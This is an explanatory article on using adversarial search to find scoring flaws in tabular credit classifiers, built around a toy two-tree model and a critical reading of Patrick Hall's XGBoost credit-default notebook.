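# Searching for adversarial examples in tabular classifiers to find flaws in their scoring logic

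## What an adversarial search on tabular data does

An adversarial search on tabular data systematically looks for inputs that a trained model gets wrong. The model, a tabular classifier, takes a row of named values, or features, such as a customer's credit limit, age and number of late payments, and assigns the row to a class, such as "will default" or "will repay". Banks use such classifiers to decide on loans, and security teams use them to detect hostile network traffic. The search changes values in a row, runs the model on the result and repeats this until the output is wrong or unintended.

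Most tabular classifiers compute a score, often a probability, and compare it with a threshold to assign the class. A lender might refuse every applicant whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5. A small error in the score can then reverse the decision only for applicants close to the threshold. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates, errors matter even far from the threshold.

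Many kinds of model can produce the score. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, is the traditional choice in credit. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, later became the standard tool for tables. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) reported that every top-ten team in a 2015 data-mining competition used its tree-boosting library. Networks pretrained on many tables have since achieved the best benchmark results, according to *FTFM* (2026), though boosted trees remain a strong practical baseline. Boosted trees are also easy to analyze by hand, which makes them useful for showing what a search is meant to find.

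### Trees, ensembles and decision paths

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on one feature, such as whether the customer is less than 1.5 months late. A row starts at the root, takes one branch at each test and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. The sequence of tests along the way is the row's decision path.

One tree is usually too weak to be useful. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes a model that sums the outputs of K trees, f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x), where each term is the number on the leaf that row x reaches in that tree. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum z is a log-odds, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Random forests have the same structure and differ from boosted trees in how they are trained.

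Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the error that the earlier trees leave. Given a tree's splits, the best value for a leaf is −G / (H + λ), where G and H are the first and second derivatives of the training loss, summed over the training rows in that leaf, and λ is a penalty that keeps leaf values small. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, a row's first derivative is its predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). So a leaf gets a positive value when its customers defaulted more often than the earlier trees predicted.

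Each leaf value reflects the training rows that reached that leaf. A new row's score is the sum of leaf values from different trees, and the model returns that sum even if no training row ever reached the same combination of leaves.

### A credit model with two trees

A model with two trees is enough to show the problem. Tree A gives −1.0 if the customer is less than 1.5 months late and +1.5 otherwise. Tree B gives +0.3 if the last payment is under 5,000 and −0.6 otherwise. The model adds the two values to get the log-odds of default, and predicts default when the sum is above 0.

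The splits divide all possible customers into four cells. A cell is a region where every row reaches the same leaves and so gets the same score.

| Months late | Last payment | Tree A | Tree B | Log-odds | Probability of default | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 | Under 5,000 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.33 | Repay |
| Under 1.5 | 5,000 or more | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0.17 | Repay |
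| 1.5 or more | Under 5,000 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.8 | 0.86 | Default |
| 1.5 or more | 5,000 or more | +1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | 0.71 | Default |

For a customer who is two months late and has just paid 20,000, tree A returns +1.5 and tree B returns −0.6, so the model predicts default with a probability of 0.71. Raising the payment to 200,000, or to the customer's entire debt, changes nothing because tree B has no further split above 5,000. To bring the sum down to 0, tree B would have to return −1.5, but its lowest leaf is −0.6. The model therefore predicts default for every late customer, however much they pay.

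Yet payment moves the score in the right direction. A payment above 5,000 lowers the log-odds of default by 0.9 for both punctual and late customers, and a larger payment never raises the score. A reviewer who checked only the direction of the effect would pass this model. But the effect is too small, since payment can move the log-odds by only 0.9 while lateness can move them by 2.5. The model still gives a customer who has just cleared the whole debt a 71% chance of default, even though they have nothing left to default on for the moment.

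Whether the fault affects decisions also depends on the threshold. A lender that set it at 0.75 would accept late customers who had paid 5,000 or more, so the fault would no longer affect those decisions, although it would still be in the score.

### Why good accuracy leaves such faults in place

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which is the share of rows kept out of training that it classifies correctly. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that this assumes the test rows come from the same distribution as the training rows. Accuracy then measures performance on the combinations of values that occur in the data, weighted by how often they occur.

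Suppose a held-out set has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are late and have made a large payment. If the model is wrong about all 20, its accuracy drops by 0.2 percentage points, which few reviewers would notice. If the set contains no such customers, the fault doesn't lower accuracy. If most of the 20 paid just over 5,000 and did default, the prediction looks correct, although the same cell also covers customers who pay off everything they owe.

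Larger models have far more places for this to happen. An ensemble that splits each of 20 features at 10 points divides the input space into 11²⁰ boxes, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Many of those boxes describe impossible customers and many share a score, but any held-out set could cover only a tiny fraction of the rest.

Random changes to the input can miss errors that a search finds, at least in images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise (standard deviation 1) made them hardly readable, but it got none right when the changes were chosen by optimisation, at a distortion of about 0.06.

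*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the large number of inputs a model takes. In a linear model, shifting each of n inputs by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A digit image in the paper's experiments has 784 pixels, while a credit table might have 20 columns, so tiny changes add up to much less in the table. More of the faults in tabular classifiers are therefore probably in rare combinations of values and at abrupt splits like the one at 5,000.

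### Adversarial examples, for attackers and for testers

In tabular data, an adversarial example is a row, found by a search, on which the model's output is wrong or unintended. The search usually finds it by altering a real row, called the starting row. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives a narrower formal definition, in which the search takes a starting row x and looks for the row x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among rows the classifier puts in a different class from x.

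A change of class does not by itself show a mistake, so the search has to look for cases in which the output differs from the truth. In the two-tree model, a customer who is two months late and has paid 6,000 has a 0.71 probability of default. Changing "two months" to "one" lowers the probability to 0.17 and flips the prediction, which is roughly what a lender would want, since a customer who is less late is a better risk. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot make the same point with road signs. If someone replaces a stop sign with a yield sign, a classifier ought to report a yield sign.

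People run such searches for two different purposes. An attacker wants a favourable score for a particular row and can change only some of its values. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in peer-to-peer lending, where applicants may misstate information about themselves. Its simulated attacks alter only features that an applicant could plausibly change, which ties the exercise to a real threat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that most earlier papers on defences lacked such a tie, because they studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security concern.

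A tester looks for faults in a model, often their own, and doesn't need to assume an attacker. The tester can change any feature, including ones that come from the lender's own records, and cares about unjustified refusals as much as undeserved approvals. The search should produce only feasible rows, meaning rows that could occur in practice. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool for this kind of testing. AURORA gives less weight to altered rows that break the rules of the table or lie implausibly far from the original. *Constrained Adversarial Learning for Automated Software Testing* (2023) connects this approach to ordinary software testing, where tools already generate unusual inputs to exercise parts of a program that earlier tests missed.

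The two-tree model shows how these purposes differ. Suppose the lender's records fix the number of months late and the applicant controls only the payment. An attacker who is two months late cannot change the prediction with any payment, so a report on attacks would count this row as robust. A tester holds lateness at two months, raises the payment to the full debt, and reports as a finding that the model still predicts default.

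The purpose of the search also affects how far it may move from its starting row. Image researchers kept changes too small for the eye to notice. Tables have no such visual test, and Silva and colleagues note that the distance limits from image work often produce rows that violate the table's structure. A tester may still prefer small changes, mainly because a fault is easier to understand when only one or two values differ.

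### Partial dependence, individual curves and Shapley values

Analysts also use summaries of how a score depends on its features, and these often suggest where to search.

A partial dependence curve shows a model's average score when one feature is set to the same value in every row of a dataset, for each value across the feature's range. If 90% of customers in the two-tree model are punctual, the curve for last payment falls from 0.38 to 0.22 at 5,000, which looks harmless. The average may also include impossible rows. Christoph Molnar's *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kilograms.

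An individual conditional expectation curve does the same for a single row without averaging, so the partial dependence curve is the mean of the individual curves. For a late customer, the curve falls from 0.86 to 0.71 and never drops below 0.5, which makes the fault visible. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves with a simulation in which a feature raised the outcome in about half the rows and lowered it in the rest, leaving the average almost flat.

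Shapley values split the difference between one row's score and the average score into a share for each feature. A feature's share is the average change in the score when its actual value is added to those already in place, taken over every possible order of adding them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that this is the only additive division with certain desirable properties, such as shares that add up exactly to the difference from the average score. A positive share does not mean that raising the feature would raise the score (Molnar, *Shapley Values*).

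The two-tree model gives a numerical example of the last of these. Suppose again that 10% of customers are late, and that half of all customers pay 5,000 or more. The average log-odds is −0.9. For the late customer with a large payment, lateness contributes +2.25 and payment −0.45, and adding these to the average gives the score of +0.9. This division correctly identifies lateness as the reason for the prediction. It doesn't show whether any payment could have reversed the prediction, which can only be found by changing the row and running the model again.

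### Where the method came from

By 2004, researchers were studying how to evade linear classifiers. The term "adversarial examples" dates from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues used it for images altered almost imperceptibly to make neural networks misclassify them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow optimisation Szegedy's team had used with a single step along the sign of the gradient, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to each input. That step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits.

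Gradient-based search doesn't work on tree ensembles because their score is flat inside each cell of the input space and jumps at the edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In a 2016 conference paper, Kantchelian and colleagues instead used a solver to find the nearest row that the model assigns to a different class. They compared boosted trees and random forests with linear models, a neural network and other models on a digit-recognition task. The tree ensembles were consistently the easiest to evade, despite competitive accuracy.

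That work still treated the search mainly as a way to evade models and to harden them against evasion. By 2019, practitioners were also using adversarial search to debug their own models, including a credit model that predicted default for customers whose payments exceeded their credit limit.

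## A worked case: payments above the credit limit scored as default

The data scientist Patrick Hall (2019) ran this search in a public notebook, written with a team at the software company H2O.ai. He trained boosted trees to predict which credit card customers would default, then looked for rows that produced striking scores. He found that customers who were months late kept a high default score even after paying more than their entire credit limit. The notebook includes the code and printed results, so readers can check what he tried and what he missed.

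Hall (2019), in *Part 2*, trained a similar model on the same data to study its errors on real customers. This model has 62 trees, while the main one has 101. The two can give the same customer different scores, so their numbers can't be mixed.

### The card data and the model

*Default of Credit Card Clients* (Yeh, 2009) covers 30,000 card customers in Taiwan in 2005. Each row has 23 inputs: the credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, plus a repayment status, a bill and a payment for each month from April to September. All amounts are in New Taiwan dollars (NT$). The outcome is whether the customer defaulted the following month, and 22.1% did.

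The repayment status counts months of delay, so 2 means two months late. A status of −1 means the customer paid on time. The data also contain the codes −2 and 0, which the notebook's list of variables doesn't explain. In a later teaching notebook, Hall (2020) labels −2 "no consumption" and 0 "use of revolving credit".

Hall trained the model on 20,946 customers and tested it on the other 9,054. He measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. The AUC was 0.793 in training and 0.781 in testing. Hall also used the test customers to decide when to stop adding trees, so 0.781 is slightly inflated, but the test AUC barely changed over the last 80 rounds.

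Hall put a monotonicity constraint on every feature, a training rule that prevents the score from moving in the wrong direction when that feature alone rises. He took each direction from the sign of the feature's correlation with default, so the score can't fall as a repayment gets later, and it can't rise with a larger limit, payment or bill. The data only weakly support the direction for bills. Their six correlations with default lie between −0.020 and −0.005, and chance alone would typically produce about 0.006 either way in a sample of this size.

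The most important feature for this model is the latest repayment status, for September. The table compares the partial dependence curve for this status with the share of customers at each status who defaulted. The default rates come from the companion notebook, which splits the data using the same random seed and set sizes.

| Latest repayment status | Average score if all customers had it | Customers with it who defaulted |
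|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 | No such customers |
| −2 (no consumption) | 0.165 | 12.4% |
| −1 (paid on time) | 0.175 | 16.8% |
| 0 (revolving credit) | 0.176 | 12.1% |
| 1 month late | 0.261 | 32.5% |
| 2 months late | 0.557 | 70.9% |
| 3 months late | 0.557 | 74.8% |
| 4 months late | 0.557 | 57.1% |
| 5 months late | 0.557 | 44.4% |
| 6 months late | 0.557 | 25.0% |

The jump between one and two months reflects a real difference in risk, since the default rate also more than doubles there. A model that gave late customers high scores would be right about most of them.

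### Searching from one late customer

To choose a starting row, Hall took the test customers with the lowest and highest scores and nine more at equal steps in between. He compared their individual conditional expectation curves for the latest repayment status. Customer 18421, at the 90th percentile, had the largest swing.

She was 24 and had a limit of NT$40,000. Her August bill was NT$20,018, of which she paid NT$1,326 in September, and she was two months late. The model gave her a 0.595 probability of default, and she defaulted.

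Hall then picked the four features with the most extreme Shapley values and tried ten values of each, in every combination. This produced 10,000 rows, each with the other 19 features unchanged. He wrote the search as nested loops and did not use cleverhans, a package that Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, recommend for users of deep learning libraries.

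The notebook doesn't list the grid, but the code and the printed rows determine it:

| Feature | Starting value | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment status, September | 2 | −2.2, −0.99, 0.22, 1.43, 2.64, 3.85, 5.06, 6.27, 7.48, 8.69 |
| Repayment status, July | 0 | The same ten values |
| Payment in September | NT$1,326 | 0, then steps of about NT$105,700 up to NT$951,298 |
| Payment in August | NT$1,355 | 0, then steps of about NT$147,100 up to NT$1,323,648 |

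The scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.609. The lowest-scoring rows had the best repayment statuses and very large payments, while the highest-scoring rows showed a customer at least five months late in both July and September, with no payments. Hall reads the low-scoring rows as a template for a fraudulent application, and the high-scoring rows as a way to get another customer refused by falsifying their record. Both ends of the range are unsurprising as descriptions of credit risk.

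### Payments that hardly move a late customer's score

Hall drew six surfaces, one for each pair of features, with the score as the height. Surprisingly, where the September status was bad, the score stayed high even as the payment grew far beyond the customer's limit. Hall concludes that "large payment amounts do not decrease probability of default" in some combinations of these four features. A second search started from customer 6898, who was one month late in September and two months late in each of the five months before. Hall reports that payments again had little effect on the score when the September status was bad.

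The notebook shows this only in the surface plots. It prints six of the first search's 10,000 rows, the three with the lowest scores and the three with the highest. None of them combines a late repayment with a large payment, so a reader can't look up the exact score of a late customer who paid over the limit.

The plots also show a worst case, because each surface covers two features and its height is the highest score over all values of the other two. Under the constraints, the highest score always comes from the most overdue July status and an August payment of zero. So the surface for September status and September payment describes customers who were more than eight months late in July, paid nothing in August, and then paid a huge sum in September. Someone who had paid well in both months might score lower, but this surface wouldn't show it.

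The same choice affects another of Hall's conclusions, that low payments alone can produce a high score. Hall and Burt point to this pattern in their figure of an example search, where low recent payments give strikingly high probabilities of default. But in the notebook's surface for the two payments, each height comes from the worst repayment statuses in the grid. Where both payments are zero, the height is 0.609, which is the score of a customer at least five months late, and the lateness probably explains much of that score.

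Predictions for real customers are firmer evidence that payments count for too little, although they come from the companion model. Hall set that model's threshold at 0.25, which best balanced catching defaulters against avoiding false alarms. At that threshold, the model predicted default for every test customer who was two or more months late, regardless of what they had paid or anything else in their records. Yet 29% of those who were two months late did not default.

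### Why the monotonicity constraint did not prevent it

Hall checked the constraints and found that they held in every test. They simply don't rule out this fault. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* describes the setting as a list with one number per feature: 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing and 0 for no constraint. For the September payment, Hall's −1 means that

f(p′, r) ≤ f(p, r) whenever p′ > p,

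where f is the score, p and p′ are two payments, and r is the rest of the row. The two sides may be equal. A model that ignored payments altogether would satisfy the constraint, and so does the two-tree model, whose score stops falling at a payment of 5,000.

The printed rows include one such flat stretch. With the best repayment statuses, September payments of NT$528,499 and NT$634,199 both gave a score of 0.027, although the August payments also differed. The flatness does no harm there because the score is already low, but the constraint also allows a late customer's score to level off at a high value.

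The constraint also doesn't cover how two features relate. A payment of NT$50,000 is more than the whole limit for customer 18421 but a modest instalment for someone with a limit of NT$500,000. Since each split in a tree tests a single feature, the trees could only approximate the comparison between payment and limit in steps: payments above 50,000 for limits below 50,000, payments above 100,000 for limits below 100,000, and so on. To learn where to place those steps, the trees need training data on customers who were late and had paid more than their limit. Hall thought the data probably contained no such customers.

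For repayment status, the constraint helps keep the score high. After the score jumps at two months late, it can't fall for longer delays, even though the default rate in the test set fell from 74.8% at three months to 25.0% at six. Few customers were that late, so those rates are unreliable, and Hall considered it reasonable to keep the two-month score for longer delays. He also suggested that a lender could refer customers more than two months late to a human case worker.

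### Can these customers default?

Hall says the high scores are wrong because at some point the payment exceeds the customer's limit, "meaning they cannot technically default". The data don't support that claim. If it were true, every such score would be an error, and nobody would need to know how the customer behaved later.

A credit limit caps what a customer may owe at one time, and a customer who pays an earlier bill can run up a new one straight away. Customer 28717 in the companion notebook paid NT$873,552 in September on a limit of NT$340,000, and her September bill was still NT$139,808. She could have defaulted on that bill but didn't, and the companion model gave her a score of only 0.011. Customer 983 paid NT$81,690 in September, which cleared his August bill of NT$81,264, and then defaulted the next month. His payment was well under his limit of NT$500,000, but his case shows that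 clearing one bill doesn't rule out defaulting on the next.

Debts can also exceed the limit. The first rows that Hall (2020) prints include a customer with a limit of NT$50,000 and a September bill of NT$64,400. That customer could have paid NT$50,000 and still owed NT$14,400. A payment above the limit should usually lower the risk of default, but can't reduce it to zero.

It is harder to tell whether these rows are possible. They make up 5,400 of the 10,000 rows in the search, and each describes a customer who is over two months late and has just paid more than her limit. All of them keep customer 18421's original bills. If the September bill is roughly the August bill minus the September payment plus new charges, her real record implies new charges of about NT$320. If the payment rises to NT$105,700 and the bills stay the same, she must have charged about NT$104,700 to the card in a month,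 which is 2.6 times her limit.

That is unlikely but possible. By the same arithmetic, customer 28717 charged about NT$837,000 in a month on a limit of NT$340,000, but she was paying on time. It would be much stranger for a customer who is months behind to pay off her whole balance and then spend several times her limit.

The timing of the repayment status matters too. The data description dates both the status and the payment to September but doesn't specify which the bank recorded first. If the status came first, "two months late" followed by full repayment is an ordinary event that a lender would want the model to account for. If the bank recorded the status after the payment, a customer who had repaid everything shouldn't still have a code of 2.

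So most of the 5,400 rows are probably impossible as written, but the weakness behind them looks real. A fairer test, which Hall didn't run, would keep customer 18421 two months late, have her pay the August bill of NT$20,018 in full, and reduce the September bill to match. The result might be worse than the original finding suggests, because under the constraint on bills a smaller bill can never lower her score and may raise it. The smaller bill that results from paying off her debt could then count as a sign of risk.

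### What the grid left out

The nonzero payments in the grid are much larger than most customers' payments. The median September payment was NT$2,100, and three quarters of customers paid NT$5,006 or less. The smallest nonzero payment that the search tried was about NT$105,700.

One customer's payments stretched the scale for everyone else. The code spaces its ten values evenly between the lowest and highest values in the test set, after widening the range by 10%. Customer 28717 paid NT$873,552 in September and NT$1,215,471 in August, and these payments produce exactly the two payment steps, 105,700 and 147,100.

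As a result, the search jumped from a payment of zero to one 2.6 times the limit. It skipped the NT$1,326 that customer 18421 had actually paid, the NT$20,018 that would have cleared her August bill, and the NT$40,000 that would have equalled her limit. The search can show that enormous payments don't help a late customer much, but not whether ordinary ones do or at what amount they stop helping. Testing ten values taken from the deciles of real payments would have required no more computation.

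The second starting row, customer 6898, partly makes up for this. He had a limit of NT$120,000 and an August bill of NT$61,763, so the first step of NT$105,700 covers his bill and stays within his limit. Hall's report that payments made little difference there is therefore better evidence of a fault than the rows above the limit, although it is also based on a plot.

The repayment statuses have a different problem. Real codes are whole numbers, but none of the ten values in the grid is. Trees accept fractions, and the average score has jumped by the time the status reaches 1.5, which suggests that they split halfway between the codes. If so, they treat each fraction like its nearest whole number, so 1.43 stands for one month late and 2.64 for three. No value stands for two months, which was customer 18421's own status and where the score jumps. This gap makes little difference here because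 the average scores at two and three months are almost the same, but on another model it could hide a fault completely.

Hall ran a third search over age, education, sex and marital status to look for groups the model might treat unfairly. The search tries ten values for sex, which has only two codes in the data. The notebook also displays customer 7411 as the starting row, while the code searches from customer 6219. Hall concludes that the model would indicate more risk if more customers were older, male or married, but his constraints impose those directions. If the model had found the opposite pattern for some group, the constraints would have suppressed it before the search began.

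### A missing repayment status scores like the best one

Hall found a second flaw before the search, while drawing the curves for repayment status. He included a missing value among the statuses, and its average score was 0.165, the same as for the code −2 and well below the 0.557 for two months late. For customer 18421, deleting the status lowers the score from 0.595 to 0.151. A lender using a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5 would predict that she will repay.

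The data had no missing values, so the model can't have learned this from customers. It follows from how XGBoost handles missing values. Every split in a tree has a default branch for rows in which the tested feature is missing, and XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training determines which branch that is. If the training data has no missing values, the default is the "yes" branch, according to a reply to pmarini's question, *xgboost handling of missing values for split candidate search*. For a test such as "status below 1.5", that is the branch for low values.

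That would make a missing value behave like a number below every split. Hall's results fit this explanation, since the scores for a missing repayment status and for −2 agree to six decimal places, both on average and for each of the eleven customers whose curves he drew. A missing repayment status helps the customer because the lowest status is the best, but a missing payment or bill should hurt because the constraints on those features make the lowest number the worst.

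Customers with complete records never trigger the flaw, and the test AUC can't reveal it. The flaw would matter if a data feed failed or an applicant could leave the field blank. Hall regarded it as both a security problem and a source of error because the latest status is the most influential feature.

### A million random rows on a single line

Hall finished with a random test, meant to find problems that a guided search would miss. He generated a million rows with values drawn from each feature's full range, widened by a third at both ends, and scored them. Then he scored the same rows again after blanking some values at random. The plot labels this version 33% missing, but the code blanks 15%.

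The million rows cover far less than they appear to. The function resets its random seed before it fills each column, so every column receives the same sequence of random numbers. Row i gets the value

x_ij = low_j + u_i × (high_j − low_j)

in column j, with a single random number u_i for all 23 columns. If u_i is 0.93, every feature sits 93% of the way up its range. The first printed row shows the effect. This customer is 93.7 years old and 9.7 months late in all six months, and has a limit of NT$1.24 million and a September payment of NT$1.08 million. Before any blanking, all the rows lie on one straight line through a space of 23 dimensions.

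Young customers with long delays never appear, and neither do late customers with small payments. The September payment never exceeds the limit, because its range ends at NT$1.16 million and the range for limits ends at NT$1.33 million. The test therefore could not have found the flaw in September payments. August payments have a wider range and exceed the limit on about 98% of the line. The printed row that comes closest to showing a late customer who paid over the limit is 4.9 months late throughout, with a limit of NT$757,971, an August payment of NT$917,771 and a score of 0.497.

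Blanking, which moves rows off the line, produced the more informative results. In the first row, removing two of the six bills raised the score from 0.500 to 0.703, which is consistent with a missing bill counting as a very low one. Another row, originally 5.7 months late in every month, scored 0.001 after blanking removed five of its six repayment statuses, its age and one payment. The three highest scores, all above 0.99, belonged to very late customers with several payments or bills missing.

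Hall concluded that his rows could make the model return nearly any probability. Without the blanks, the printed scores don't go above about 0.5, so the extremes are largely due to the missing-value flaw, which he had already found by changing one feature at a time. Setting the seed once, before the loop over columns, would have drawn each feature independently and made the test much broader.

### The repairs Hall proposed

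To address the excessive weight on repayment status and the odd combinations with payments, Hall suggested editing the finished model, regularising it more strongly, or blanking some values during training. Blanking repayment statuses would make the trees rely more on other features. It would also give XGBoost examples from which to learn where to send missing values, so it might reduce both flaws.

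Other proposals add checks around the model without changing it. Scoring-time assertions, which are rules applied to each row or score while the model is in use, could send known adversarial rows to a review queue or alert IT staff. In an example from Hall and Burt that is close to this case, a rule checks for large prepayments when a model predicts that a wealthy customer is about to default. Hall also proposed training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal rows and does badly on unusual ones, to detect anomalies such as those in the random test. He recommended watching for the discovered patterns as the customer base changes.

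Hall proposed assertions that insert missing values at scoring time when a row contains an unreliable combination, which would be risky on this model. If a rule blanked the repayment status of every late customer who had paid more than the limit, their scores would drop, but only because the model scores a missing status as the best possible one. Blanking the payment instead would probably raise their scores, since the model would treat it as a very small payment. The missing-value flaw has to be repaired before these assertions can work, and the notebook does not try any of the repairs.

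## Deciding what counts as a wrong score

An adversarial search needs a way to tell which scores are wrong, but an altered row doesn't describe a real cardholder, so it has no recorded outcome to check the score against. Hall's code copied customer 18421's outcome, default, onto all 10,000 of her altered rows and calculated each row's error as −ln(score). The largest error, 3.62, went to rows with the best repayment statuses and September payments above NT$500,000, which scored 0.027. That low score is probably about right, and it counts as the worst error in the search only because the code assumes that a customer who pays enormous sums on time would default as the real one did.

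Testers have to judge altered rows some other way. They can look for a decision that flips when the true class should have stayed the same, a score that moves the wrong way when the correct direction is known, a feature that affects the score when it shouldn't, a broken business rule, or a disagreement with a simpler model. Each test relies on its own assumption about credit and can miss faults that another would catch.

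### Flips that should not happen

Let f(x) be the score of row x, h(x) the class the model assigns and c(x) the true class. If the model is right about the starting row x, an altered row x′ fails the flip test when

h(x′) ≠ h(x) although c(x′) = c(x).

Nobody can observe c(x′), so testers usually assume that it equals c(x) as long as x′ lies within a small distance of x.

That assumption must fail somewhere, because any model that accepts some applicants and refuses others has a boundary with nearly identical applicants on either side. In the two-tree model with a threshold of 0.25, a punctual customer who pays 4,999 scores 0.33 and is predicted to default, while one who pays 5,000 scores 0.17 and is not. The changed prediction alone is weak evidence of a flaw, but halving the estimated risk for one extra dollar is hard to justify.

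A stricter test ignores a flipped decision when both scores lie close to the threshold. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues describe a flip that this test would count. Two 25-year-old men differ only in spending, 55K against 50K, yet the model confidently approves one and confidently refuses the other.

Unlike an image of a handwritten digit, a customer's record also has no single correct class. Among Hall's test customers who were two months late, 71% defaulted, so two people with the same record could easily have different outcomes. For rows like these, it makes more sense to ask whether the score is a reasonable probability.

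### When a flip is correct

A customer who actually repays a debt should get a better score, and if that moves her across the threshold, the changed decision is correct. A developer who treated the change as an error and trained the model to prevent it would be teaching the model to ignore repayment.

Lenders may even want to find such flips. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got a refused applicant approved, and the search for one looks the same as the search for an adversarial example. Both minimise

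d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*),

where d is the distance between the rows, d′ is the distance between the model's output and the desired output y*, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats them as formally equivalent and examines why only one of them seems to explain anything. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. Molnar, in *Adversarial Examples*, separates them by purpose, defining an adversarial example as a counterfactual meant to deceive the model rather than interpret it. This distinction is not much help to a tester, because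 the row is the same whatever the purpose of the search.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes adversarial examples, which must be misclassified, from counterfactual explanations, which only have to change the output. A counterfactual explanation should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example need not be. In his example, a bank refuses an applicant a loan. She would have got it with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. She would also have got it by claiming two more pets than she has, which is an adversarial example because owning pets doesn't help her repay the loan.

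The distinction also separates faults in the model from fraud. Suppose the applicant lies about her salary and the model approves her. The model scored the row correctly, since someone with that salary should get the loan, but the salary is false. The lender needs to check payslips, and retraining the model won't help. In the pets example, the approval would be unjustified even if she had told the truth.

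### Scores that move against a known direction

Testers often know which way a score should move even when they don't know what it should be. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define the usual test for a feature i that should raise the output:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A failure is a pair of rows, neither of which needs a label. In one example, a decision tree sets loan sizes based on income and the length of the applicant's current contract. In its five training rows, longer contracts go with equal or larger loans, and the tree fits all five. But it gives an applicant with an income of $30,000 a "high" loan if the contract length is 9 and only a "medium" loan if it is 10.

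Sharma and Wehrheim also define a strong version, in which the other features may differ in any way. This is too strict for credit. If two applicants have the same income, the rule applies in both directions and forces their outputs to be equal, so the model could not use any feature except income. Sharma and Wehrheim's weak group version, in which several features may rise together while the rest stay fixed, is more practical.

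A model can get every single direction right and still rank two events wrongly. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, compare pairs of features. If a counts serious late payments, b counts milder ones and r is the rest of the row, then for any k > 0 the risk should satisfy

f(a, b + k, r) ≤ f(a + k, b, r).

They tested this on a public credit dataset that records how often each borrower was 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late. One of their neural networks computes a separate risk value for each count and adds them up. Its score moved in the right direction for every feature, and it ranked the features correctly wherever their counts were equal.

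Even so, a borrower with one late payment of each kind had a risk value of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. A borrower with none of the mildest kind, two of the middle kind and one of the worst had a lower value, 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Someone who had just become 30 days late could therefore improve their score by waiting another month to pay. Comparing AUC did not reveal this problem, since all four networks in the comparison had an AUC of about 0.80.

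Directions should come from knowledge of lending. Hall imposed his directions during training, so a direction test on his model can only confirm that XGBoost applied them, including the doubtful direction for bills.

### Features that should not matter

Some features should have little or no effect. If x and x′ differ only in such features, the test requires

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest change the tester will tolerate. For a credit model, the tester might change a customer's recorded sex, keep everything else fixed and compare the two scores. A lender that wants sex to have no effect sets δ to zero. Hall considers it reasonable to demand that demographic changes have no great effect on a person's prediction. In his own demographic search, they moved the score much less than repayment status did.

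Tree ensembles can be checked more broadly than one customer at a time. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues verify whether an ensemble is sensitive to chosen features (*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, 2025). Naik, Garg and colleagues count the regions of the input space where the ensemble is sensitive (*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, 2026).

A model passes this test automatically if the feature isn't one of its inputs. Hall notes that traditional credit scoring in the United States leaves out demographic variables and uses them only after training, to check for unequal outcomes between groups. Other inputs can still act as proxies for the omitted variables, and changing a value the model never receives can't reveal that.

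### Broken business rules

A written rule can cover relations between features that no single direction captures. It has the form "if condition A holds for row x, then f(x) ≤ b". For example, a lender might require a score of at most 0.5 whenever the latest payment clears the whole debt. The two-tree model breaks this rule, because it gives a late customer a 71% chance of default however much they pay.

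The test depends on the rule being correct. For example, a rule based on Hall's mistaken claim about payments above the limit would set b to zero and mark nearly every score for customers who make such payments as an error.

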